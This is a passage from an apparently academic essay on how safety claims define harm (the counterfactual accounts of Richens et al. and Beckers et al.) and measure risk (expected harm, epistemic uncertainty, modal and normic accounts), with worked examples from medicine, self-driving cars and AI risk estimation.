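Bradley concluded in 2012 that the notion of harm is "a Frankensteinian jumble", in a passage that Beckers and colleagues quote. He thought that the counterexamples to the comparative account seemed fatal, that no rival account had gained acceptance, and that harm "should be replaced by other more well-behaved notions". For safety, the obvious replacements are deaths, injuries and lost money, which people can count without settling what harm is. This would suit engineers, and ISO/IEC's list is already close to it, but counting deaths has a drawback too.

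### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Richens and colleagues illustrate that drawback with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. Both treatments give 80 per cent survival, so counting deaths cannot distinguish them. Yet doctors favour treatment 1 because it never kills a patient who would have lived.

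To capture this preference, they define harm with a structural causal model. Such a model is a set of equations that calculates each variable from its causes and from some background factors that nobody observes. With the equations in hand, one can keep a patient's background factors fixed, change the treatment, and work out what would have happened to the same patient. The harm that an action does is then

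h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y′ | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)}

where the sum runs over every possible outcome y′. Here a is the action, x the context and y the outcome that followed. The symbol ā stands for a default action, and Y_ā is the outcome that the default would have produced. U is the user's utility function, a number for how well off the user is. The formula takes each outcome that the default might have led to, finds how much better off the user would have been, counts zero if the user would have been no better off, and averages the results by probability. Averaging h over all the outcomes that might follow an action gives its expected harm, which someone can calculate before acting.

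For the two treatments, let survival have utility 1, death have utility 0, and the default be no treatment. The model has three independent background traits. Half of all patients are robust enough to recover untreated, 40 per cent are resistant to treatment 1, and 20 per cent have a fatal allergy to treatment 2.

A patient on treatment 1 dies only if they are resistant and not robust. Every such patient would have died without treatment, so the expected harm is 0. A patient on treatment 2 dies if they are allergic, and half of the allergic patients are robust and would have lived without treatment, so the expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

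| Out of 100 patients | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survive | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| Live only because of the treatment | – | 30 | 40 |
| Die only because of the treatment | – | 0 | 10 |

Each treatment saves a net 30 patients relative to no treatment. Richens and colleagues prove that, in general, an action's gain in expected utility over the default equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. Anyone who maximises expected utility will therefore accept an extra unit of harm for an extra unit of benefit.

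They express a preference against harm by subtracting a penalty and maximising U − λh, where λ (lambda) measures how averse the decision-maker is to harm. Treatment 1 scores 0.8 whatever λ is, and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so any positive λ favours treatment 1.

The size of λ matters once the survival rates differ. Suppose a better version of treatment 2 cured 90 per cent and killed 10 per cent, half of whom would have lived untreated. It would score 0.9 − 0.05λ and beat treatment 1 only if λ were below 2. The mathematics does not determine the value of λ. A decision-maker who sets it at 2 wants three extra patients saved for each patient killed who would have lived untreated.

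### Objectives that ignore what would have happened

Richens and colleagues prove that no fix without counterfactuals, such as penalising deaths after treatment 2 more heavily than deaths after treatment 1, produces the same behaviour everywhere. They call an objective factual if one can calculate it from actions, contexts and actual outcomes alone, as with the rewards in standard machine learning. They call an action strictly harmful if some alternative has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. Their theorem covers any case where the user's preferences among the default and two other actions depend on how the actions turn out. In such cases, for every factual objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes will make a system that maximises the objective choose strictly harmful actions, even if it retrains in the new conditions.

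For example, if the two drugs swapped mechanisms, treatment 1 would kill robust patients with an allergy and treatment 2 would be harmless, but both survival rates would stay at 80 per cent. The factual objective depends only on those rates, so it would still favour treatment 1, even though that is now the harmful one. An agent that maximises U − λh would switch to treatment 2, and for any positive λ it never makes a strictly harmful choice.

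The theorem guarantees that a bad change exists, but not that it is likely. It also uses "harmful" in the counterfactual sense, so it will not worry people who think only survival rates matter. The agent that switches also has to know the new causal model, which is a strong assumption.

Aversion to harm is different from aversion to risk. In another of their examples, an AI assistant manages Alice's investment, which has an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. The assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it and return $80, or make a trade that adds $10 for certain. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade, however risk-averse it is, and sometimes cancels the investment, because it treats market swings as if it had caused them. An assistant that is sufficiently averse to harm makes the trade.

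They also tried the method on aripiprazole, an antipsychotic, using a model of dose and response fitted to data from randomised trials. The dose with the greatest expected improvement in symptoms was 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Lower doses could cut expected harm by 90 per cent while reducing the expected improvement by only 2 per cent, or halve the harm while reducing the improvement by 0.2 per cent. But utility here consists only of symptom severity, so a patient counts as harmed only if their symptoms would have been milder without the drug, and side effects do not count. The calculation also assumes that whatever makes a patient respond unusually at one dose carries over to other doses, which researchers cannot check with a trial that gives each patient a single dose.

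### A default outcome and a swerving car

Beckers and colleagues define harm with causal models too, but they use a default utility, a level of well-being that serves as the standard, where Richens and colleagues use a default action. An act harms someone if two conditions hold:

- The person's actual outcome has a lower utility than the default.
- The act, rather than some alternative act, caused that outcome rather than a better one.

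The harm is strict if, in addition, the alternative act would not have left the person with something even worse.

The word "caused" refers to a definition of actual causation that Halpern developed for cases of preemption. To test whether an act caused an outcome, we imagine the alternative act, but we may keep other facts as they actually were. The cannonball did not kill Batman, because he was already dead. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, Batman lives. The heart attack therefore caused his death, and if the default is being alive, it harmed him.

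The default utility explains why Batman does not harm Robin by keeping the golf clubs. Robin had no reason to expect any, so the default is having none, and Robin's actual outcome is not below it. If Robin were Batman's caddy and had received new clubs every season, the default would be having clubs, and Batman would have harmed Robin by keeping them. By the same reasoning, failing to tip a waiter harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects one.

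The main example concerns a self-driving car that detects a stationary car ahead on a highway. The collision is 8 seconds away, but by the manufacturer's standard a driver needs 10 seconds to take control. The car steers into the safety fence and injures its driver, Bob. Hitting the stationary car would have injured him much more severely. Suppose Bob's utility is 1 if he is uninjured, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the stationary car, and that the default is 1.

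Suppose first that the car could only steer into the fence or do nothing. It did not hit the other car, so we may hold that fixed. Bob would then have been uninjured if the car had not steered into the fence either. Steering into the fence therefore caused his injury, and his utility of 0.5 is below the default, so the car harmed him. But if the car had really done nothing, it would have hit the other car and Bob's utility would have been 0, so the harm is not strict. The manufacturer can argue that the car was right to steer into the fence.

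Bob disagrees. He says the car should have alerted him, and that he would have swerved into the oncoming lane and back again without injury. This adds a third option to the model. If Bob is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him, because alerting him would have led to a better outcome. The model doesn't settle who is right, but it shows that the dispute is about whether alerting Bob was a real option and what he would have done.

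One can apply the formula from Richens and colleagues to the same car. They also allow a path-specific version of harm, which leaves out some of an action's effects. They use it for cases of preemption, such as when Alice robs Bob a moment before Eve would have. Alice harmed Bob under this version because it leaves out the effect of her theft on Eve's plans.

| Account | Default | Further choice | Result for Bob |
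|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues | The car does nothing | Count all effects | No harm |
| Richens and colleagues | The car does nothing | Leave out the avoided collision | Harm of 0.5 |
| Richens and colleagues | The car alerts Bob | Bob would have steered clear | Harm of 0.5 |
| Beckers and colleagues | Bob is uninjured | Two options for the car | Harm, but not strict |
| Beckers and colleagues | Bob is uninjured | Three options, and Bob would have steered clear | Strict harm |
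| Beckers and colleagues | Bob has the fence injury | Either set of options | No harm |

Each row follows exactly from its inputs, and either account can reach almost any verdict if someone chooses the inputs to suit.

Under both accounts, the faulty software did not harm the child it selected unless someone assigns a high utility to not existing. The formula needs a utility for the child under the default action, where the child does not exist. The other account could set the default utility at good health, which would put the child below the standard, but it also requires that the software caused the child's condition rather than a better one, and none of the software's options would have made this child healthy.

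### Where the two accounts disagree

Beckers and colleagues object that a default action can never be harmful under the rival definition, because the definition measures harm against the default itself. Suppose a doctor follows the clinical guidelines, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. The doctor clearly harmed the patient, but if following the guidelines is the default, the formula counts zero harm. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison, and that anyone asking whether the drug hurt the patient should compare giving it with giving no drug. This answers the objection, but only by leaving the choice of default to whoever asks the question.

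The critics also complain, with some justification, that modellers can get the result they want by choosing which causal paths to leave out. Richens and colleagues describe two cases with identical causal models. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing $2. In the other, Alice shoots Bob to spare him from being tortured to death by Eve. Richens and colleagues think that Alice harmed Bob only in the theft. They get this result by leaving out her effect on Eve in the theft but including it in the shooting, although nothing in the model supports treating the cases differently.

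The definition with a default utility also has counterexamples. In one from Richens and colleagues, a soldier is drowning while two enemy snipers watch. One sniper will shoot the soldier if an officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies. Nothing the officer could have done would have saved the soldier. But the sniper waiting for a rescue did not fire. If we hold that fact fixed, a rescue would have succeeded, so under the definition the officer counts as having harmed the soldier.

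The definition also changes the verdict on the two treatments, because it compares an act with every alternative. Some patients who die on treatment 1 would have lived on treatment 2. In the model above, these are the patients who are resistant, not robust and not allergic, or 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 16 per cent of all patients. If survival is the default, treatment 1 harms all of them, even though they would have been no better off untreated. It might be fair to say that a doctor harmed these patients if the doctor could have identified them in advance, but it is odd to say that the drug did.

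### Objections and successors since 2022

Statisticians have objected to judging harm by what would have happened to each individual. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, contrast this approach with an "interventionist" definition, under which a treatment is harmful if it lowers a patient's expected utility, given what the doctor can know about that patient. By this definition neither treatment in the example is harmful, since both raise the chance of survival from 50 to 80 per cent.

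Interventionist harm has a practical advantage because an ordinary trial can measure it. Nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated, so a trial generally cannot show how many patients a drug killed who would otherwise have lived. For treatment 2, the survival rates alone are compatible with any expected harm from 0 to 0.2. If all the allergic patients would have died of the disease anyway, the drug harmed nobody, and if they were all robust, it harmed 20 in every 100. The figure of 0.1 comes from assuming that allergy and robustness are independent.

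Sarvet and Stensrud also warn that, in general, more people will die if policymakers penalise counterfactual harm. This is hard to dispute, because a policy that minimises deaths cannot have more deaths than a policy that also pursues something else. But supporters of the penalty already accept this, since they think that killing a patient is worse than failing to save one. Sarvet and Stensrud's later *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) argues that both notions of harm lead to equivalent decisions in uncontroversial settings. The decisions can differ when harm gets more weight than benefit.

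*Russian roulette* (Gelman and Mikhaeil, 2024) shows how strange the results can then be. A player must choose between an old revolver that kills with probability 1/6 and a new one that kills with probability 1/7, and the outcomes are independent. Switching to the new gun has a 6/42 chance of saving a player who would have died with the old one, and a 5/42 chance of killing a player who would have lived. If a death caused by switching counts twice as much as a life saved by it, the player should keep the more dangerous gun, which is absurd. The harm penalty has the same flaw, because if the old gun is the default, anyone whose λ is above 0.2 would refuse to switch.

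They propose treating the player's chance of survival as the outcome, and comparing 6/7 with 5/6 before giving losses any extra weight. They do not think this is right for every case. Suppose the numbers describe two antidotes to a snakebite, each of which fails in people with a particular genetic condition. Switching antidotes would then sacrifice particular people to save others, so preferring the existing antidote makes more sense.

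*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) defends the asymmetric weighting against the charge of incoherence. It proves that such preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, provided they range over everything that could have happened and not just over what did. It also applies the roulette numbers to a judge's choice between releasing people before trial and imposing cash bail. Bail prevents a new arrest for about 14 per cent of people and causes one for about 12 per cent. A judge who gives more weight to harm that the state inflicts might reasonably choose release. Harm-averse preferences therefore need not be irrational, but a coherent preference can still be a bad one, as in the case of the player with the revolver.

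Another objection is that comparing treatments in pairs can go round in a circle. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, construct three options for tuberculosis:

- Without treatment, 1/6 of patients die and the rest keep a latent infection.
- Strong antibiotics cure half of the patients, with side effects, and leave the other half with an extensively drug-resistant infection.
- Weak antibiotics cure 1/6 without side effects and leave the rest with a less resistant infection.

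Strong antibiotics make at most half of the patients worse off than no treatment would, and weak antibiotics make at most half worse off than strong ones would. But weak antibiotics make between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients worse off than no treatment would. A hospital that switched from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then to weak ones, would make at least as many patients better off as worse off with each switch, yet most patients would end up worse off than if it had done nothing.

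The circle depends on counting how many patients lose, regardless of how much they lose, and on changing the baseline at every step, as each new treatment becomes the standard of care. The score U − λh avoids the circle if everyone keeps the same default and utility function, because each treatment then gets a single number. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to rank treatments by expected utility, but that ranking depends on the exact utilities chosen. They give two sets of utilities that order the outcomes the same way, but one ranks strong antibiotics first and no treatment last, while the other reverses the ranking.

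Other work applies counterfactual harm where a default is easy to find. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) deals with software that helps an expert classify cases. The baseline is the expert working alone, so the software does harm only when the expert would have been right without it. The aim is to keep average harm below a bound that the user sets. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how far an observer can infer an AI system's beliefs about the harm it does. They also measure harm against a baseline decision, which the observer has to supply.

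### Who chooses the default

Both definitions are exact, and neither uses the word "safe" or a synonym, so either could replace H in the schema without making it circular. But both take a utility function and a default as given, which adds at least two parameters to the schema.

The utility function has to represent someone's preferences. Richens and colleagues use the user's. Beckers and colleagues normally use those of the person affected, but they suggest that the parent's view might count when a parent refuses to buy a child ice cream. A safety claim about a car also has to cover pedestrians, who are not users. Someone must also decide what the function includes. For AI, Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham (2025) propose in *Risk of What?* that it include psychological harm.

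The default causes more trouble. Beckers and colleagues expect people to disagree about it and call this a feature of their definition. For example, people who disagree about whether a doctor harmed a patient in great pain by euthanasia may be using different defaults. This is a convincing account of how people argue about harm, and it explains why not leaving a tip counts as harm in one country but not in another.

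It is less helpful to someone who has to certify a system. Beckers and colleagues describe an AI that reads brain scans more accurately than doctors but sometimes misses an operable tumour. A patient dies after it misses one. The family compares this with what a doctor would have found. The hospital says that using the AI is the best policy, and that only outcomes possible under that policy should count.

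The number of patients an AI harms depends on the default it is compared with. Suppose that, out of 100 patients with operable tumours, doctors would miss 10 and the AI misses 6, including 2 that doctors would have caught. Compared with doctors, the AI harms 2 patients and benefits 6. Compared with leaving the scans unread, it harms nobody, and compared with a perfect reading, it harms 6. If a regulator allowed one harmed patient in 100, the AI would pass only if the default were leaving the scans unread, even if everyone agreed about what the AI did and what each patient wanted.

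Using a default therefore mostly shifts the problem to the choice of default. This is still an improvement, because the parties can see what they disagree about, and a regulator can set the default before anyone tests the system. Anyone can apply defaults such as "no treatment" or "the expert working alone" without an opinion about safety.

Other defaults make the definition circular again. For a self-driving car, a natural default is what a careful driver would have done, but it is hard to say what makes a driver careful without mentioning safety. Defaults based on duty can have the same problem. Richens and colleagues decide the golf clubs case by asking whether the giver had an ethical obligation to hand them over. A developer's obligations plausibly include building a safe system. If the default is the system the developer ought to have built, we have to know what a safe system is before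 we can say whether the actual system did harm.

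## Risk: how possible harm is measured

In the schema for safety claims, R is the measure of risk. People who agree about what counts as harm may still disagree about which of two systems is safer if one often does a little harm and the other very occasionally does a lot. ISO/IEC's definition of risk combines the probability of harm with its severity but does not specify how, and different ways of combining them can rank the same two systems in opposite orders.

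### Expected harm

Most risk analysts multiply. They list the possible outcomes, multiply the probability p of each by its severity s, and add up the results:

R = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ

Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. If a machine has a 1 in 100 chance of killing one person in a given year and a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 20, its expected harm is 0.01 × 1 + 0.001 × 20 = 0.03 deaths a year. The measure became common after the Rasmussen Report, a 1975 study of accidents at American nuclear power stations.

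The main argument for using expected harm is the law of large numbers. If repeated trials are independent and the probabilities stay the same, the average result gets closer to the expected one as the number of trials grows. Suppose one AI system makes a dangerous error in 1 in every 1,000 prescriptions and another in 0.9 in every 1,000. Over a million prescriptions, the first will make about 1,000 errors and the second about 900, and the second has a 99 per cent chance of making fewer. Anyone who keeps choosing the option with less expected harm will almost certainly end up with less actual harm.

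The errors have to be independent, though. Copies of one AI model share its flaws, so a million prescriptions from that model may be closer to one trial than to a million separate ones.

Calculating expected harm also requires a single numerical scale for severity. We need to know how many broken legs would be as bad as a death, not just that a death is worse. For example, a grid that Transportstyrelsen, the Swedish transport agency, uses to explain aviation risk scores probability and severity from 1 to 3 and multiplies the scores. The rarest event of the worst kind and the most common event of the mildest kind both get 3 points. If the worst severity scored 10 instead of 3, the order of severities would be the same, but the rarest event of the worst kind would get 10 points. The products are meaningful only if the scores reflect how much worse one harm is than another. Analysts often avoid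 the problem by counting only deaths and assuming that lesser harms rise and fall with them.

### Two medicines and a single choice

In an example from the philosopher Niklas Möller, a society must choose between two medicines. Medicine A has a 0.00001 chance of killing a million people, and medicine B has a 0.5 chance of killing 30. Otherwise, neither medicine kills anyone.

| | Medicine A | Medicine B |
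|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 10 | 15 |
| Chance of any deaths | 0.001% | 50% |
| Most deaths possible | 1,000,000 | 30 |

Medicine A has less expected harm, but a critic of the measure can reasonably call B safer because B cannot kill more than 30 people. The law of large numbers does not help defend the measure if the society chooses only once. It would not help much even if the society chose 100,000 times, because there would still be a 37 per cent chance that A had never killed anyone.

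Another defence of expected harm does not depend on repetition. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms of rational choice acts as if maximising an expected value, even in a single choice. But their axioms do not require a million deaths to be exactly a million times as bad as one. Losing a million people at once might destroy a society that would survive losing them separately. If the catastrophe is worse than 1.5 million separate deaths, A's expected harm rises above 15 and B becomes the safer medicine.

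Which medicine is safer therefore depends on more than the figures, though the example does not refute expected harm as a measure. A is safer for someone who mainly wants to avoid any deaths, and B for someone who mainly wants to limit the worst case. A single expected value hides this difference, which matters most for harms such as human extinction, where there can be no second trial.

### Two bridges and what nobody knows

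The probabilities themselves may be unreliable. In another of Möller's examples, you are walking alone in the jungle and come to an old wooden bridge that looks unsafe, but local villagers have told you that bridges of this type collapse less than 1 time in 10,000. On a different walk, a team of scientists accompanying you examines a bridge carefully and puts the probability of collapse at 1 in 5,000. The second figure is at least twice as high, yet it would be reasonable to feel safer on the second bridge.

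The difference is epistemic uncertainty, a lack of knowledge about the probabilities or outcomes themselves. In *Analysing Safety* (2005), Möller objected that defining safety as the inverse of risk leaves out "deficiencies in knowledge". In *Safety is more than the antonym of risk* (2006), Möller, Sven Ove Hansson and Martin Peterson argued that safety depends on epistemic uncertainty as well as on probability and severity.

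Bayesians, who treat a probability as a degree of belief, have a good reply, which is that your probability should allow for the chance that the villagers' figure is wrong. If you are 90 per cent confident in their figure of 1 in 10,000, but think there is a 10 per cent chance that the true figure is 1 in 100, your probability of a collapse should be 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 1 in 900. That is much higher than the second bridge's 1 in 5,000, so ordinary probability explains why the second bridge feels safer.

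The reply is convincing for one traveller on one bridge, but uncertainty can still matter when many people depend on the same unknown. Suppose that two bridge designs each have an estimated 1 in 5,000 chance of failure after this kind of adjustment. Long records show that the first design fails at that rate. The second is new, and engineers are 98 per cent sure that it never fails but think there is a 2 per cent chance of a flaw that makes it fail 1 time in 100. If 1,000 people each cross a different bridge, the expected number of collapses is 0.2 for either design. With the old design there is an 18 per cent chance of at least one collapse, and rarely more than one. With the new design there is a 98 per cent chance of none and a 2 per cent chance of about ten. Uncertainty about a shared design or a widely copied AI model therefore creates a small chance of a large loss, as with medicine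 A.

Critics of the Bayesian reply also ask where the 10 per cent and the 1 in 100 came from, since the traveller more or less made them up. Some decision theorists would prefer to give a range, such as "between 5 and 20 per cent", rather than pretend to know more. Hansson points out in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that experts who supply exact probabilities have been wrong before, and that a rational decision-maker should allow for this. In *Safe Design*, Hansson (2006) observes that some engineering strategies also deal with hazards that "cannot be assigned meaningful probabilities". For example, an engineer who replaces flammable materials with fireproof ones does not need to know how often a temperature control would have failed.

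### Whether safety is the antonym of risk

If safety depends on something that risk leaves out, the two are not simply opposites. The risk researcher Terje Aven replied in 2009 that this conclusion depends on defining risk as expected harm. He defines it more broadly, as possible consequences and the uncertainty about them. On that definition, the unexamined bridge is both riskier and less safe, so safety is the opposite of risk. The Society for Risk Analysis agreed in its 2018 glossary, which Transportstyrelsen quotes, that high safety means low risk and vice versa.

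This dispute is largely about wording. Möller and Aven agree that the villagers' low figure does not make their bridge the safer one, but they disagree about whether to call the uncertainty that figure leaves out part of risk. The simplest choice for the schema is to follow Aven and include uncertainty in R, since the schema compares only R with the limit L.

However, the broad definition has no agreed way to combine uncertainty with probability and severity. One workable rule is to compare L with the top of a range. Suppose the villagers' bridge might collapse anywhere between 1 time in 100,000 and 1 in 100, and the scientists' bridge between 1 time in 6,000 and 1 in 4,000. If L is 1 in 1,000, only the scientists' bridge passes. This rule is exact and does not use the word "safe", but somebody has to decide how wide the range should be.

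It also follows that research can make a bridge safer even if nobody touches the bridge. Möller accepts something like this. *Analysing Safety* concludes that a strictly objective concept of safety is unattainable, and that we should aim for an intersubjective one, which different people can share. A safety claim then has to specify whose evidence counts.

### How easily harm could happen

Some philosophers would replace probability altogether. Duncan Pritchard proposed a modal account in *Risk* (2015), on which risk depends on how little would have to change for the harm to occur. ("Modal" refers to possibility.) Pritchard compares two hidden bombs:

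- The first bomb explodes if six particular numbers come up in the national lottery.
- The second explodes if the weakest horse in the Grand National wins by ten furlongs, the worst football team left in the FA Cup beats Manchester United by ten goals, and the Queen spontaneously speaks a sentence of Polish in a speech.

In the example, each bomb has a 1 in 14 million chance of exploding. Pritchard thinks the first bomb is much riskier, because it would explode if just a few lottery balls fell differently, while the second would explode only if the world were very different. To make this more precise, philosophers order possible worlds by how similar they are to the actual one. The risk of an event then depends on how similar the actual world is to the closest world in which the event happens.

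*In defence of the modal account of legal risk* (Pritchard, 2022) applies the idea to nuclear power. A plant with one very reliable safety system may still be a single malfunction away from disaster. Adding a second system that starts when the first one fails makes disaster more remote as well as less probable. Engineers think about safeguards in this way, but an engineer who used only probabilities would add the second system too.

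The evidence from the bombs is weak. In *Varieties of Risk*, Ebert, Smith and Durbach (2020) put the two cases to 105 people. Most preferred to be near the second bomb, but a majority judged the risks equal, and only about a third judged the first bomb riskier. Some may not have believed the odds they were given. A bookmaker quoted 5,000 to 1 for a football result like the one in the example, and three independent events at those odds would all happen with a probability of about 1 in 125 billion.

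The modal account also has the awkward consequence that anything that actually happens was at maximal risk of happening, because no world is more similar to the actual world than the actual world itself. Ebert and colleagues imagine someone about to drill into the wall of a 1970s house in Western Australia. If the wall contains asbestos, the risk that it does is maximal, whatever the evidence suggests. The driller therefore cannot judge the risk to be low without first concluding that there is no asbestos, and after that no longer needs a judgement of risk.

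Pritchard replies that actual risk differs from a reasonable assessment of it. Someone with incomplete information can still ask which measures would make harm more remote. Grossi, in *Are all truths maximally risky?*, accepts the awkward consequence and treats modal and probabilistic risk as both legitimate notions. Neither response gives the driller a way to find the level of risk before knowing what is in the wall. Ebert (2026), in a talk also called *Varieties of Risk*, still held that the modal account is unsuited to the purposes a notion of risk has to serve.

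A draft paper, *Uncertainty, Change, and Three Accounts of Risk*, objects that the modal account makes the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI low by definition, because such a catastrophe would transform the world. This objection seems to confuse the size of a harm with the size of the change needed to cause it. The lottery bomb would kill many people, but Pritchard counts its explosion as a close possibility because only a few balls would have to fall differently.

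The draft has a better objection. Suppose two possible harms are equally probable, but one is more remote and slightly more severe. The remote one still counts as the smaller risk by this measure, so someone who keeps choosing the smaller risk in such cases will cause more harm over time.

### Whether harm would need explaining

Ebert and colleagues offer another alternative, the normic account, on which risk depends on how normal the harm would be. An event is abnormal if, given the evidence, it would call for a special explanation. A car that will not start just after a service calls for one, such as a dead battery, but six particular lottery numbers coming up does not, since some numbers had to come up. The normic account therefore gives the same result as Pritchard's in the bomb case. But because it makes risk depend on the evidence, the driller can judge that the risk of asbestos is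 low and still turn out to be wrong about the wall.

The normic account also supports what Ebert and colleagues call checklist reasoning. People often conclude that the risk of being late for work is low because the risks of a breakdown and of a traffic jam are each low. This inference can fail when risk is measured by probability. If an AI system could cause a disaster in 100 independent ways, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the probability of a disaster is about 10 per cent. The inference is always valid on the normic account, because the risk that at least one of several events happens is only as high as the risk of the most normal one.

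This is a serious defect for anyone responsible for a large population. *Reverse-Engineering Risk* (O'Sullivan and Mace, 2024) describes a city council planning a marathon for 10,000 runners, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a fatal cardiac arrest. Any particular death would be abnormal, so the normic risk that somebody dies is low. But the probability of a death is about 10 per cent, and the council needs that figure to decide whether to buy defibrillators. A company whose chatbot has a million conversations a day is in the same position.

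Lotteries are also a problem for both alternatives to probability. Ebert and colleagues describe a third bomb, which explodes if six particular numbers between 1 and 99 come up in a lottery. The odds are about a billion to one, but the explosion would be as normal and could happen as easily as with the first bomb. On both accounts, the two bombs are therefore equally risky, which is hard to believe. Ebert and colleagues accept that the normic account has limits, and suggest that there are at least two legitimate notions of risk.

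O'Sullivan and Mace also propose a use for each account. They think the normic account suits an individual making a single decision, such as a symptomless runner considering a marathon, because such a person rarely has relevant statistics. They think probability suits decisions about populations, and modal risk suits enquiries in which nobody's evidence matters. The division is plausible, but the claim about individuals is its weakest part. A runner who learns that the chance of dying is 1 in 100 should worry more than one who learns that it is 1 in 100,000, even if both deaths would call for an explanation.

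### Three dosing systems

Each of the three accounts can lead to a different choice of AI system. Suppose a hospital must choose software to set drug doses for the coming year, and the only possible harm is one fatal overdose.

- System 1 starts the year by drawing one of 10 million equally likely random numbers. The hospital knows that exactly one of them would lead to a fatal dose, but not which one.
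- System 2 involves no chance. It has passed thorough tests, and two independent programs check every dose. The hospital puts the probability of a death at 1 in 100,000. Unknown to anyone, all three programs misread a patient's weight if a nurse types a comma instead of a decimal point. No nurse will do so this year, although one easily could.
- System 3 killed a patient last year, and the supplier has not said whether it has fixed the fault. The hospital puts the probability of another death at 1 in 100. In fact the supplier has fixed the fault and added several safeguards, all of which would have to fail before anyone died.

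| | Probability of a death, on the evidence | How much would have to change | Would a death need a special explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 1 in 10 million | One random number | No |
| System 2 | 1 in 100,000 | One keystroke | Yes |
| System 3 | 1 in 100 | Several safeguards | No |

System 1 is safest on the probabilistic account, system 2 on the normic account and system 3 on the modal account. The hospital should choose system 1. It cannot use the modal ranking, which depends on facts that nobody there knows. If it followed the normic ranking, it would accept a probability of death 100 times as high because a death from system 2 would be more surprising. That surprise does not protect patients, though it might matter afterwards when investigators look for someone to blame.

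### Estimating AI risk without accident records

Measuring risk by probability requires evidence from which to estimate the probabilities. Airlines have long records of flights and accidents, and American regulators require that failures which would prevent a safe landing occur less than once in a billion flying hours. Few such records exist for the most serious harms from AI. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, add that developers have no blueprint of a model's internal logic, because training produces that logic, and that outside researchers often lack access to the model. They conclude that uncertainty about AI is largely epistemic, meaning that it comes from limited knowledge. They also warn against treating a model's score on a test of dangerous abilities as a measure of risk, since an ability is only a source of risk.

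Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, try to estimate harm from a model's abilities. For cyberattacks, they multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. They first estimate these factors for attackers who make little or no use of AI, then ask experts how much a model with a given test score would change them. In an invented example, if 100 groups each made 10 attempts a year, 2 per cent of attempts succeeded and each success caused $500,000 of damage, the yearly total would be $10 million. If AI doubled the attempts and raised the success rate to 3 per cent, the total would be $30 million, with AI adding $20 million.

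Because the experts are unsure, each gives a most likely value and a range. A computer then draws values from these ranges thousands of times and calculates the damage each time (Monte Carlo simulation). This produces a distribution of possible losses, which can be used to find, for example, the probability that annual damage exceeds $1 billion. It avoids the main weakness of a single expected value, since medicines A and B would produce visibly different distributions.

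The simulation adds no evidence, though. If each of the four factors could be three times too high or too low, the product could be wrong by a factor of 81, and only better data would narrow that range. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their models are hard to check because data are scarce. They also explore using language models as estimators, after comparing their answers with those of human experts, because few people are expert in both AI and a particular danger. This may save time, but language models learn from human writing, so their agreement with experts is weak evidence that either is right.

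A large survey of expert judgement has similar limits. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds, and let them read each other's reasons and revise their answers. The experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 if there were no further efforts to reduce the risks. For dangerous capabilities, such as deception and weapons design, their average estimate was 21.5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 16.9 to 26.4.

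That interval shows how much the average might have varied with a different sample of experts. It does not mean that the true probability is likely to fall within it, because experts who share a mistaken assumption can produce a narrow interval around a wrong number. Saeri and colleagues state that their figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

Their scale also shows how hard it is to measure different harms together. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. Treating the first two thresholds as equal implies that a death is as bad as losing $100,000. Two levels lower, the scale groups 1 to 99 casualties with losses of $1 million to $100 million, or about $1 million per casualty. Saeri and colleagues recognise that the thresholds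 may not be equivalent, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong at the same level as more than 100 million deaths. An expected harm calculated from such a scale would depend heavily on how it equates different kinds of harm.

When risk is calculated as a sum of probability times severity, any outcome the analyst leaves out adds nothing to the total. Some outcomes may be left out because nobody has thought of them. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that AI differs from other sources of risk partly because people cannot easily anticipate what harmful events would look like, and gives a biological weapon designed with AI as an example.

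Numerical estimates are still useful. An explicit estimate shows which assumption the result depends on, and later events can prove it wrong, which they can't do with a vague phrase like "significant risk". But for AI at present, R usually measures what some group believes on limited evidence, so anyone making a safety claim should specify the group and the evidence.

### What to put in for R

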